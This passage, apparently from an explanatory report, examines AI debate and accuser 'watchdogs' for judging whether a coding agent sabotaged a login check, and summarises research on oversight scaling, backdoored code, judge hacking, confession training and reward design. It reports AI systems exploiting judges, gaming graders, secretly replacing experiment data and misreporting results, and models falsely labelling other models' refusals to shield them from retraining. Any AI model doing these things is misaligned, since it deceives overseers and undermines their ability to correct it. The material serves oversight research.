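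Discussion did not reliably improve judges' accuracy. When people talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion with two AI models, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Panels of identical models were less accurate when they had to agree, with groups of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came mainly from groups in which two of the three judges had been given the true general view. Accuracy in those groups fell from about 93% to 82%. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude became slightly less accurate. The different models also had different personas, so either difference could explain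 the improvement. For the login dispute, these results suggest it is safest for the engineers to write down their verdicts and confidence separately before they talk to one another.

### When the accused is more capable than its overseer

These experiments mostly compare judges at one level of ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between an overseer and the AI it oversees grows. They had models of many strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. In a direct contest, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games out of eleven.

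Two of the games resemble accusations. In Mafia, one killer hides among five villagers, and the players talk, accuse one another and vote on whom to remove. In the backdoor game, one model adds a hidden fault to a working program. The fault must not affect the program's normal tests, but it must cause a wrong output on an input the model has chosen. Another model reads the code and decides whether it looks suspicious. The other two games are ordinary debate, with the judge as overseer, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

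Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

These estimates assume that a company can oversee the strongest system in stages, with each model checking a slightly stronger one and then, if all goes well, becoming the next overseer. They are not success rates from actual contests at that gap. In all four games, the estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

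Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. That figure is far higher than the scores for the other games, but random players almost never win those games. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges were more accurate, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. If that holds for accusations, a company should use the most capable judge it can trust.

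Mafia is the closest of the four to a dispute about purpose, because the players have no log to check and must judge one another by what they say. In one game, a villager says that if she were the killer, she would be "doing exactly what I'm doing now". An accused agent's explanation is likewise weak evidence of innocence if a guilty agent would give it too. As the models became more capable, they improved faster at finding the killer than at avoiding detection when they played the killer.

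In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their faults worked. When a fault did work, stronger models were no better at getting it past the reader. This suggests that people may still be able to find sabotage as coding agents improve. But each fault was in a single short program and was often obvious to people, and nobody argued about the code. The weakened login check might depend on how forty files interact, and the agent would be there to explain it away.

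### How accurate a verdict would have to be

In the experiments, each answer was usually equally likely to be right. Accusations are different. The manager may know that 90% of the watchdog's reports about effects are true, but think it only 10% likely that the agent meant to cause harm. The next table shows how far a verdict should move her in each case, if the judge is equally accurate about true and false accusations:

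| Accuracy of the verdict | Effect (90% likely) if upheld | Effect if dismissed | Sabotage (10% likely) if upheld | Sabotage if dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | 92% | 87% | 13% | 8% |
| 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | 95% | 79% | 21% | 5% |
| 88% (Khan and colleagues) | 99% | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| 94% (Khan and colleagues, confident verdicts only) | 99% | 36% | 64% | 1% |

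Even at 88% accuracy, a verdict that the effect did not happen is more likely wrong than right, and so is a verdict of sabotage. The manager would need a verdict that is about 99.4% accurate to become 95% sure of sabotage, and one that is about 99.9% accurate to reduce her belief in a reported effect from 90% to 1%.

A judge can get more accurate verdicts by refusing to rule when she is unsure. The 94% in the last row comes from keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which left about two thirds of the questions. This depends on judges knowing when they are right. When Michael and colleagues' judges said they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. In the 2026 experiments, people who gave a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, and they were that confident in only about a quarter of verdicts.

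The risk also adds up over time. A judge who misses 12% of true accusations will more likely than not have missed at least one after six. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit on damage to nuclear reactor cores of less than one event in 10,000 years of operation. If an AI company faced five true accusations a year, each as grave as reactor core damage, its judges could wrongly dismiss only about one in 50,000 to meet that limit.

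The manager can check the effect of the agent's action with a test login, but her only evidence of the agent's purpose is the verdict. She should therefore not treat the agent as a saboteur on the basis of one debate.

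## How wording and speaking order shift verdicts of guilt

Most of the debaters in these experiments simply argued as well as they could, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (October 2026) told some of theirs to use particular rhetorical tricks, to see whether this would change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one AI debate about who was to blame in a detective story and then named the culprit. Of the published experiments with human judges, this one seems closest to a dispute over guilt.

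### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

The researchers chose four short mysteries with known solutions, including one about a missing quarterback and one about a diamond necklace. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had most often blamed. In three speeches, each debater described the scene using facts that suited its case, made its accusation, and then answered its opponent without adding new evidence. Neither debater could invent facts, and the judges had not read the story.

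Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones. To make an altered debate, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four manipulations, and left the other side's speeches exactly as they were. They applied each manipulation to the true side and to the false side, in two versions each. The table describes the manipulations, with invented examples from the login dispute, and gives the estimated shift in verdicts towards the side that used them:

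| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | What a watchdog might do | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changed where it repeated facts the judge had already read | Bring every argument back to the deleted line that opened its report | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | Say that the agent is either a saboteur or incompetent | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
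| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms that added nothing | Call the missing test a "temporal credential-validation regression" | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and gave an additional reason | Spend a page on three edits that need a sentence each | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Together, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The side that spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when its own speeches were manipulated and 50% when its opponent's were, and the shift is half of that gap. So in a debate that would otherwise split the judges evenly, a side that used a manipulation would win roughly 59% of the verdicts.

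No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The plan allowed for only about 80 judges per manipulation, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size or to tell which manipulation works best. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches gave three reasons instead of two, and a judge may reasonably find three more convincing.

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges who had read a manipulated debate correctly said which side was biased, and 11% identified the type of bias. The judges who identified the biased side had ruled in its favor 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may protect a judge from it, but the researchers asked only after the verdict, so some judges may simply have said that the side they had already rejected was biased.

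### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is weak evidence that speaking first helps, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so judges may have done worse on the second pair because those stories were harder.

Carro and colleagues, however, cite their own earlier work, in which judges tended to favour the second speaker when it could read the first speaker's argument before writing its own. In an accusation, the watchdog normally speaks first and the accused speaks last. These conflicting results give good reason to think that order can matter, but they don't show whether it would help the watchdog or the accused.

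### What the detective stories leave out

Four stories are a small sample of the ways evidence can point to the wrong suspect. The researchers also tested each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. They generated a new version of any debate that failed. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect.

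Because the unmanipulated side's speeches stayed the same, that side rebutted the original argument, not the manipulated one. It never had a chance to point out that its opponent was offering a false choice or hiding a weak point behind technical terms. Irving and colleagues relied on this kind of reply in 2018, when they suggested that a debater could win by pointing out its opponent's attempt to manipulate the judge. The detective study shows that judges are susceptible to these tricks, but it doesn't test how well an opponent that can respond to them would protect the judge.

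Both debaters in the study spoke as accusers, not as the accused, and the judge had to pick one of two suspects. The login agent can instead argue that the watchdog has not proved its case, without naming another culprit, and the engineering manager can agree without deciding what really happened. The agent may also sound evasive or self-serving in a way that a third party would not, and the study doesn't show how judges react to that.

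### When a judge's mistakes are predictable

The researchers told their debaters which tricks to use. An AI system rewarded for persuading judges might find such tricks by itself, and models have already learned some in training, such as writing "The judge is convinced" into their own answers. Winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

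In the dispute about a million logins, the watchdog claimed at least 5,000 expired passcodes when there were only about 40. Suppose that 5,000 of the logins with valid passcodes took place in the hour after the clocks went back, and that the manager always misreads the times in that hour and concludes that the passcodes had expired. She would still judge 99.5% of all logins correctly. But a watchdog that knows about her mistake can claim exactly those 5,000 logins. Whichever of its minimums the agent disputes, the debate ends on a login from that hour, and she rules for the watchdog. If her mistakes were random, the watchdog would win only about once in 200 debates, and a second check would usually correct the error.

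Narrowing makes this worse, because it lets the debaters influence which question the judge answers. Her average accuracy is then a poor guide to her accuracy on the question a dishonest debater steers her towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, where the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial, meaning the claims on which a debater could most easily mislead the judge.

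The proofs about debate do not cover this problem. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the proofs treat debate as a shortcut through a long checking procedure and assume that the full procedure would give a safe answer. Even if the manager spent 25 years checking every login, she would count 5,000 too many, and a perfectly played debate would reproduce her mistake. Buhl and colleagues list designing debates that reduce the effect of systematic human error as an open problem for their safety case.

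If a judge is swayed by style, the side that exploits this better gains an advantage, whether or not it is right. In the detective study, one manipulation multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.4. If a debater could use all four manipulations at once and their effects multiplied, an even contest would become roughly 80 to 20. Nobody has tested this, and Liu and colleagues warn that the biases may interact. If both debaters used the manipulations equally well, the effects might largely cancel out, which is another reason to choose debaters of equal ability.

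Some experimental evidence suggests that an opponent limits how much a persuader can reduce a judge's accuracy. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post about a simple image task, a judge that could not adapt became less accurate as a lone persuader grew more capable. With two opposed persuaders, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly constant. But debate barely did better than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random views of the image, so the opponent apparently kept the judge from getting worse without adding much information.

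Replacing the manager with an AI judge would not remove the problem. Suttle and Lillis, two academics in Ireland, tested 20 models as judges in legal cases. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* explains that they randomly assigned advocates to sides and repeated the procedure 24,000 times, so that a preference for one advocate had to come from its arguments and not from the case. Suttle told Legal Futures that the models' legal conclusions are "substantially shaped by the arguments presented to them" (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*). This alone doesn't prove that the models judged badly, since a good argument ought to influence a judge. But an AI company could use the same design on accusations with known answers to identify debaters that win by persuasion, because they would keep winning whichever side they were on.

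### Checklists

In the detective study, 242 judges explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on things like a suspect's motive or opportunity were right 46% of the time. This is an association, and the researchers did not test whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence improves their verdicts, so it does not establish that the manager should concentrate on the log and ignore speculation about motives. Judges who mentioned physical evidence may have been more careful in general, or may have had a story with clearer physical clues. Testing the advice would require giving it to a randomly chosen half of the judges.

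Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before reaching a verdict. They cite court research in which checklists and similar procedures made different judges' rulings more alike. But more consistent rulings are not necessarily more accurate. If every engineer at the company misreads the same hour of the log, they could all follow a checklist and still reach the same wrong answer.

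A more direct test of guided checking found no overall benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Everybody saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

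The experiment had enough people to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also had no opposing debater, and the model under examination wrote its own checking questions. A company should avoid that last feature by having somebody other than the watchdog or the accused write the checklist. For the login dispute, it might ask:

- Which entry in the version history shows the deletion, and have I opened it?
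- Has anybody logged in with an expired passcode on a copy of the new system?
- What would the transcript look like if the agent had made an honest mistake?

The manager can answer the first two questions using evidence that neither side's wording can change. The third is less useful because she has to imagine the answer, and a persuasive debater can influence what she imagines.

A company could also try to remove the rhetoric. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest model judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative format, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A guilty agent has little reason to cooperate, so the cooperative format suits honest disagreements better than accusations of sabotage. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes having a third model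 watch a conversation between a person and a possibly manipulative AI. A warning from the third model might help the manager, since most of the detective study's judges could not say which side was biased. But the third model might have the same blind spots as the other two.

### Varied speaking order

Experimenters already control for speaking order. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, seeing only the previous rounds. They then made a second transcript of every debate with the two sides' speeches swapped. This prevents the order from favouring one side across a whole experiment, but each judge still reads one side first.

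For a single accusation, the company could have two engineers judge the same debate, each reading the speeches in a different order. The watchdog would first file a short statement of the charge and its evidence, so that the accused knows what to answer. The two sides could then write their speeches simultaneously. If the engineers reach opposite verdicts, the order may be one reason, and neither verdict should count for much. This takes an hour of a second engineer's time, and nobody has measured how many wrong verdicts it would prevent.

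Irving and colleagues suggested asking the judge for her opinion after different statements to see whether it settles. The manager can do this by recording her estimated probability of guilt after each speech, which takes little effort. An estimate that settles may still be wrong, but if hers still swings towards whoever spoke last at the end of the debate, the debate is not working and she has good reason not to rule.

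### Explicit standards of proof

A court does not convict just because guilt seems more likely than innocence. The closest equivalent in the debate experiments is to keep only the verdicts judges gave with high confidence, which improves accuracy but leaves many disputes undecided.

A standard based on how sure the judge feels is open to judge hacking, because a persuasive debater can make her more confident without making her more accurate, as the lone consultants did in Carro and colleagues' experiment. It would be safer for the company to specify before the debate starts what evidence a guilty verdict requires. For a finding of sabotage, it could require an entry showing that the agent knew expired passcodes were forbidden, and reruns in which the agent still weakens the check after reading a clear reminder of the rule. No experiment has tested this kind of standard in a debate. Such a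 standard would lead the manager to dismiss some true accusations, especially against agents that write down little of their reasoning.

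## Rewarding the accuser without rewarding false accusations

If the company trains its watchdog, it will probably reward accusations that the manager upholds. Her verdicts then affect more than the case in front of her, because the watchdog learns from them which accusations are worth making. Suppose the watchdog gains 1 point when she upholds an accusation, loses *c* points when she dismisses it, and gets 0 for staying silent. If she would uphold an accusation with probability *p*, making it earns on average

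*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The watchdog should therefore accuse only when the manager is more than 50% likely to agree if *c* = 1, or more than 80% likely if *c* = 4.

### How large the penalty should be

Let *t* be the share of true accusations that the manager upholds and *f* the share of false ones. A watchdog that knows the agent is guilty wins with probability *t*, and one that knows the agent is innocent wins with probability *f*. For the watchdog to do best by accusing only guilty agents, *c*/(1 + *c*) must lie between *f* and *t*. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.3, *c* must be between about 0.43 and 4. With *c* = 0.2, accusing an innocent agent earns 0.16 points on average, so the watchdog does best by accusing every agent. With *c* = 5, accusing a guilty agent loses 0.2 points on average, so it does best by never accusing.

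Usually the watchdog is unsure. If it thinks the agent is guilty with probability *q*, its chance of winning is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. With the same manager and *c* = 1, accusing pays when the watchdog is more than 40% sure. With *c* = 3, it has to be more than 90% sure. The company can therefore use the penalty to set how much suspicion justifies an accusation, but it has to know *t* and *f* first. The next table shows how the penalty depends on the judge, using three accuracies from the experiments with human judges and assuming that she is equally accurate about true and false accusations:

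| Judge's accuracy | Penalties that make honesty pay | Penalty that requires the watchdog to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.74 to 1.36 | 1.3 |
| 70.1% | 0.43 to 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 88% | 0.14 to 7.3 | 4.1 |

Using the same penalty for every kind of charge could deter some true accusations. Suppose the manager is right 88% of the time about acts and effects but only 57.6% of the time about purpose. If the company sets *c* at 4.1 for everything, the watchdog will report deleted lines and working exploits, but it will never allege sabotage, however strong its evidence. The company would need a smaller penalty for charges about purpose, and the range that works is so narrow that a slightly wrong estimate of the manager's accuracy could lead the watchdog to accuse nobody or everybody.

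*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same kind of scoring for tests of language models. A test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, and would give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examined give no credit for "I don't know", so on those tests a model that guesses always does at least as well as one that admits ignorance. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the instructions, which also lets the company check whether its watchdog responds to it. The company could give the watchdog the same transcripts twice, once with a low penalty and once with a high one. If the watchdog makes the same doubtful accusations both times, it is not taking the risk of error into account.

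But an exam has an answer key, whereas the watchdog's reward depends on a person's judgment, which can be wrong. The watchdog is penalized as much for a true accusation that the manager cannot follow as for a false one, and it is rewarded as much for a false accusation that convinces her as for a true one. Training can also change *f*, because a watchdog that becomes more persuasive may win more of its false accusations. With *c* = 1, the watchdog gains on average by lying once *f* passes 0.5.

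### What critics learn when a failed accusation costs nothing

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic for which *c* was in effect 0. In the mathematics debates of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver and the critic were copies of one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. A weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's was the share against it. The critic could therefore expect almost no reward for conceding, but might gain a vote or two by raising a false objection.

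The formula predicts that such a critic will always object, and by the end of training the critic rarely conceded, though it often had early on. This happened even though its instructions called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. When the researchers replaced these instructions with ones that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, the critic learned the same behaviour. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority. With *c* = 1, a quibble that won one vote in eight would have lost 0.75 points on average.

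The solver still benefited from having this critic. Its best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a solver trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, while the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, although it still relied on shortcuts. These figures come from three training runs without a critic, four with one and one with the correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference.

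They also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate. They now think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. 150 words is enough to explain a mistake in algebra, but a watchdog may need more to explain how a fault in the login code depends on several files.

Wells, Velja and colleagues found more serious exploitation of the judge in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated solutions to competition mathematics problems in front of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The critic again earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solver at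 first and then condemn the solution in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. It called correct work incomplete and inadequate in harsh, emotive language. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because training had raised *f*: the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge took longer to be affected, but its verdicts drifted in the same direction.

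The solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if the purpose of the debate is to train the solver, since nobody will use the critic afterwards. When the debate is about an accusation, however, the company needs the verdict. A watchdog that uses the same strategy could condemn innocent agents while making future agents more careful. The published result comes from a single training run of each kind, with each speech limited to 768 tokens, so it shows that such behaviour can arise but not how often it will.

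Wells and colleagues propose two repairs. Both sides could write their final statements at the same time, or the critic could receive a large penalty when the solver shows that a criticism is spurious. The second repair amounts to raising *c*. In a real accusation, somebody other than the accused would have to decide which criticisms are spurious, because a guilty agent would say that all of them are.

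Older experiments gave reasons for both hope and caution. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in that debater's answer at the end of the debate. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so neither had to decide whether an accusation was warranted. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model for finding faults in code (McAleese et al., 2024), did have to decide this, and it sometimes reported faults that did not exist.

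### Rewarding the truth instead of the verdict

The company may not need to reward the watchdog for winning. Gould, Martin and colleagues tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this selection made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most successful criticisms brought no statistically significant gain. If an untrained critic is good enough, the company can avoid giving it any reason to make false accusations. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that solvers trained against a fixed critic did no better than solvers with no critic, perhaps because a solver learns during training to beat a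 critic that never adapts. The first study's ten questions are too few to settle the disagreement.

The company could also reward the watchdog for being right in cases where the company already knows the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained critics in two ways using known answers. One critic earned rewards for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The other earned rewards for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them.

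For the login dispute, this suggests training the watchdog on a mix of code in which the company has planted known faults and code it has checked thoroughly. The watchdog would gain 1 point for a true accusation and lose *c* for a false one, whether or not the manager agreed with it. The threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) would then apply to the chance that the agent is guilty rather than the chance that the manager agrees. The main weakness is that a watchdog may learn to recognise planted faults and behave differently around real ones. Planted faults are also much better for teaching a watchdog about acts and effects than about purpose, because motives are harder to plant than holes in the code.

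The watchdog can also earn a respectable score by accusing only in the easiest cases, because silence earns 0 whether it correctly clears an innocent agent or misses a guilty one. The company could subtract points for missing a planted fault, but on real runs it usually won't know that there was anything to find. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw, and this did no better than having no critic, so adding a neutral outcome may not help.

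### Why a zero-sum reward discourages confession

A zero-sum debate also gives a guilty agent no incentive to confess. The agent loses 1 point when the manager upholds the accusation and gains *c* when she dismisses it. If it confesses, it loses 1 point for certain. If it denies the charge, the manager may wrongly dismiss the accusation, so its average result is −*t* + *c*(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, that is a loss of only 0.6. The difference shrinks as the manager becomes more accurate, but even if she is never wrong, confessing earns no more than denying.

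The company could reduce the penalty for agents that confess. Suppose an agent that denies the charge loses 1 point if the manager upholds it and nothing if she dismisses it, while an agent that confesses loses *a* points. A guilty agent gains by confessing if *a* is less than *t*, but an innocent agent gains by confessing falsely if *a* is less than *f*. With the manager's figures of *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, *a* has to be between 0.3 and 0.8. For a charge about purpose, where she may be right only 57.6% of the time, it has to be between 0.42 and 0.58. An innocent agent has more reason to confess when the manager is less accurate. The reduction also lowers the penalty for misbehaviour for an agent that plans to confess afterwards.

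### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the reward for confessing from the reward for the work. After answering, the model receives a second prompt for a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing reward.

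OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not only those where the model misbehaved, so if it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to report about 9% of its misbehaviour. Most of the missed confessions resulted from confusion or undetected mistakes.

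The company then tested whether the model would learn to deceive the reward model that scored its confessions. One task required alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, but the model that graded the answers was bad at counting. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader's accuracy fell. The same weak grader also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model in training confessed to nearly all its failures.

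Barak, Wu and colleagues explain this result in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026). Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. When the model then has to report on what it did, a lie may again succeed 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the grader accepts such a confession more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more reward than lying. They compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating, so confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't deter it.

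A confession is easy to check because it identifies what went wrong, while a denial gives the grader much less to check. A reader of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post about this argument, objected that when a model reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the original work. The reader expected confession training to help while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, but much less once they are good at it.

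The tests also suggest that models admit what they did more readily than why they did it. In one test, the instructions said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. Most of the failures they read were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. The login agent might similarly admit that expired passcodes work without saying why it accepts them.

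An agent may disclose more when asked direct questions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of case studies on Anthropic's research blog, gives an example. In a simulated AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment, secretly replaced its key data with zeros and reported a successful run. The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini admitted what it had done and later wrote that her questions had left it no room to lie by omission. Before the debate begins, the engineering manager could ask the agent equally specific questions, such as whether any login that used to fail now succeeds.

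She should still check a confession as carefully as a denial. In another run of the same simulation, a reviewer caught Gemini after it had faked the results. Gemini reasoned that confessing to being a misaligned agent would start a large investigation, which would stop the experiment it objected to.

### Watchdogs that protect the accused

An accuser and an accused could also cooperate. A zero-sum reward gives two copies of the same model no reason to do this, because their combined reward is always zero. But the accused may lose more than the accuser gains. Suppose the accuser gains 1 point when an accusation is upheld, and the accused loses 3 because the company also withdraws it. If the accuser stays silent, both get 0. An accuser that maximizes their combined reward would then stay silent about a true charge, because exposing its copy would lower the total by 2 points.

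Lynch and colleagues found that models sometimes protect other models without any reward or agreement. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to maintain a mass surveillance system. Other models then had to label whether Claude had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers told each model that the company would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way.

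Each model gave 90 verdicts. Claude Mythos Preview labelled the refusals "compliant" 85.6% of the time, and four other Claude models did so between 62.2% and 83.3% of the time. Rates for models from other companies ranged from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. In their written reasoning, Claude models often recognised that the agent had refused, then chose the false label to keep the refusal from being trained away. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would count against the behaviour, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the expected consequences must have affected the labels.

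The same thing happened when a model carried out the whole investigation itself. Claude Opus 4.6 questioned another model in a simulation, then wrote a report and a verdict. When a "non-compliant" verdict would have led to retraining against the refusal, Opus falsely judged the model compliant in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs ended in a false verdict. In one case, the report described the refusal accurately and still concluded that the questioned model had complied. A manager who reads only the watchdog's verdict would miss such a contradiction, which is another reason to make the watchdog cite the record.

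These results do not show that Claude models will hide sabotage. Many people would approve of the refusals, and the researchers chose cases involving issues that Claude models tend to care about. They did not look equally hard for causes that might move GPT or Gemini, so the differences between companies may be misleading. But a watchdog may well share some of the accused's values, particularly if both come from the same developer. Lynch and colleagues have observed an agent sabotaging an experiment it objects to and, separately, a judge covering up for a model whose objection it shares. They have not observed both in the same case, where no human would be alerted.

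When the researchers made the question stricter by specifying that any refusal, delay or failure to act counted as non-compliance, even for ethical reasons, false labels from Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. But in 75.6% of cases it now gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose one. Keeping the original question but adding an explicit option to decline also reduced false labels, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 16.7% of the time.

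The company should therefore give its watchdog three choices: accuse, clear or decline. It should not penalize the watchdog for declining, but it should send the case to another model or a person, because the watchdog may have declined to avoid reporting something it found. The company could also avoid telling the watchdog what will happen to the accused, but this only partly helps. When Lynch and colleagues left out the consequences, Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of the refusals, and in the cases they inspected the models mostly reinterpreted the question instead of mentioning the consequences.

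### Ten guilty runs in ten thousand

Even a watchdog with good incentives will make many false accusations if few agents are guilty. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve real sabotage. The watchdog flags 90% of the guilty runs and only 2% of the innocent ones, and the manager then judges each flagged run after a debate. The table shows what happens if she upholds 80% of true accusations and either 30% or 5% of false ones:

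| Stage | Guilty runs | Innocent runs | Share that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Watchdog flags the run | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Manager upholds, *f* = 0.3 | 7.2 | 60 | 11% |
| Manager upholds, *f* = 0.05 | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

About 24 of every 25 flags are false, even though the watchdog judges about 98% of runs correctly. After the debates, the less careful manager clears 140 innocent agents but finds 60 guilty. Even the more careful manager is more likely to be wrong than right when she finds sabotage. For 95% of those findings to be correct, the watchdog could flag no more than about one innocent run in 1,300.

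The penalty *c* also has to fit these numbers. A watchdog that is only 4% sure of each accusation would win about 8% of them with the more careful manager, so it would stop accusing if the penalty were above about 0.09. That would protect the innocent agents, but the nine guilty runs would go uncaught. With *c* = 1, the watchdog expects to gain from an accusation only when it is at least 60% sure. The company could let it report weak suspicions without penalty and apply *c* only to formal accusations. The watchdog would then have a reason to investigate its 209 suspicions before asking for an hour of the manager's time.

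The table also assumes that the manager is no more likely to misjudge an innocent run the watchdog has flagged than any other innocent run. This is often false, because the evidence that misled the watchdog may mislead her too. Suppose 50 of the 200 innocent runs look very much like sabotage, and she upholds 80% of the accusations against these runs but only 5% of those against the other 150. She then condemns about 47 innocent agents instead of 10, and the share of upheld accusations that are correct falls from 42% to 13%.

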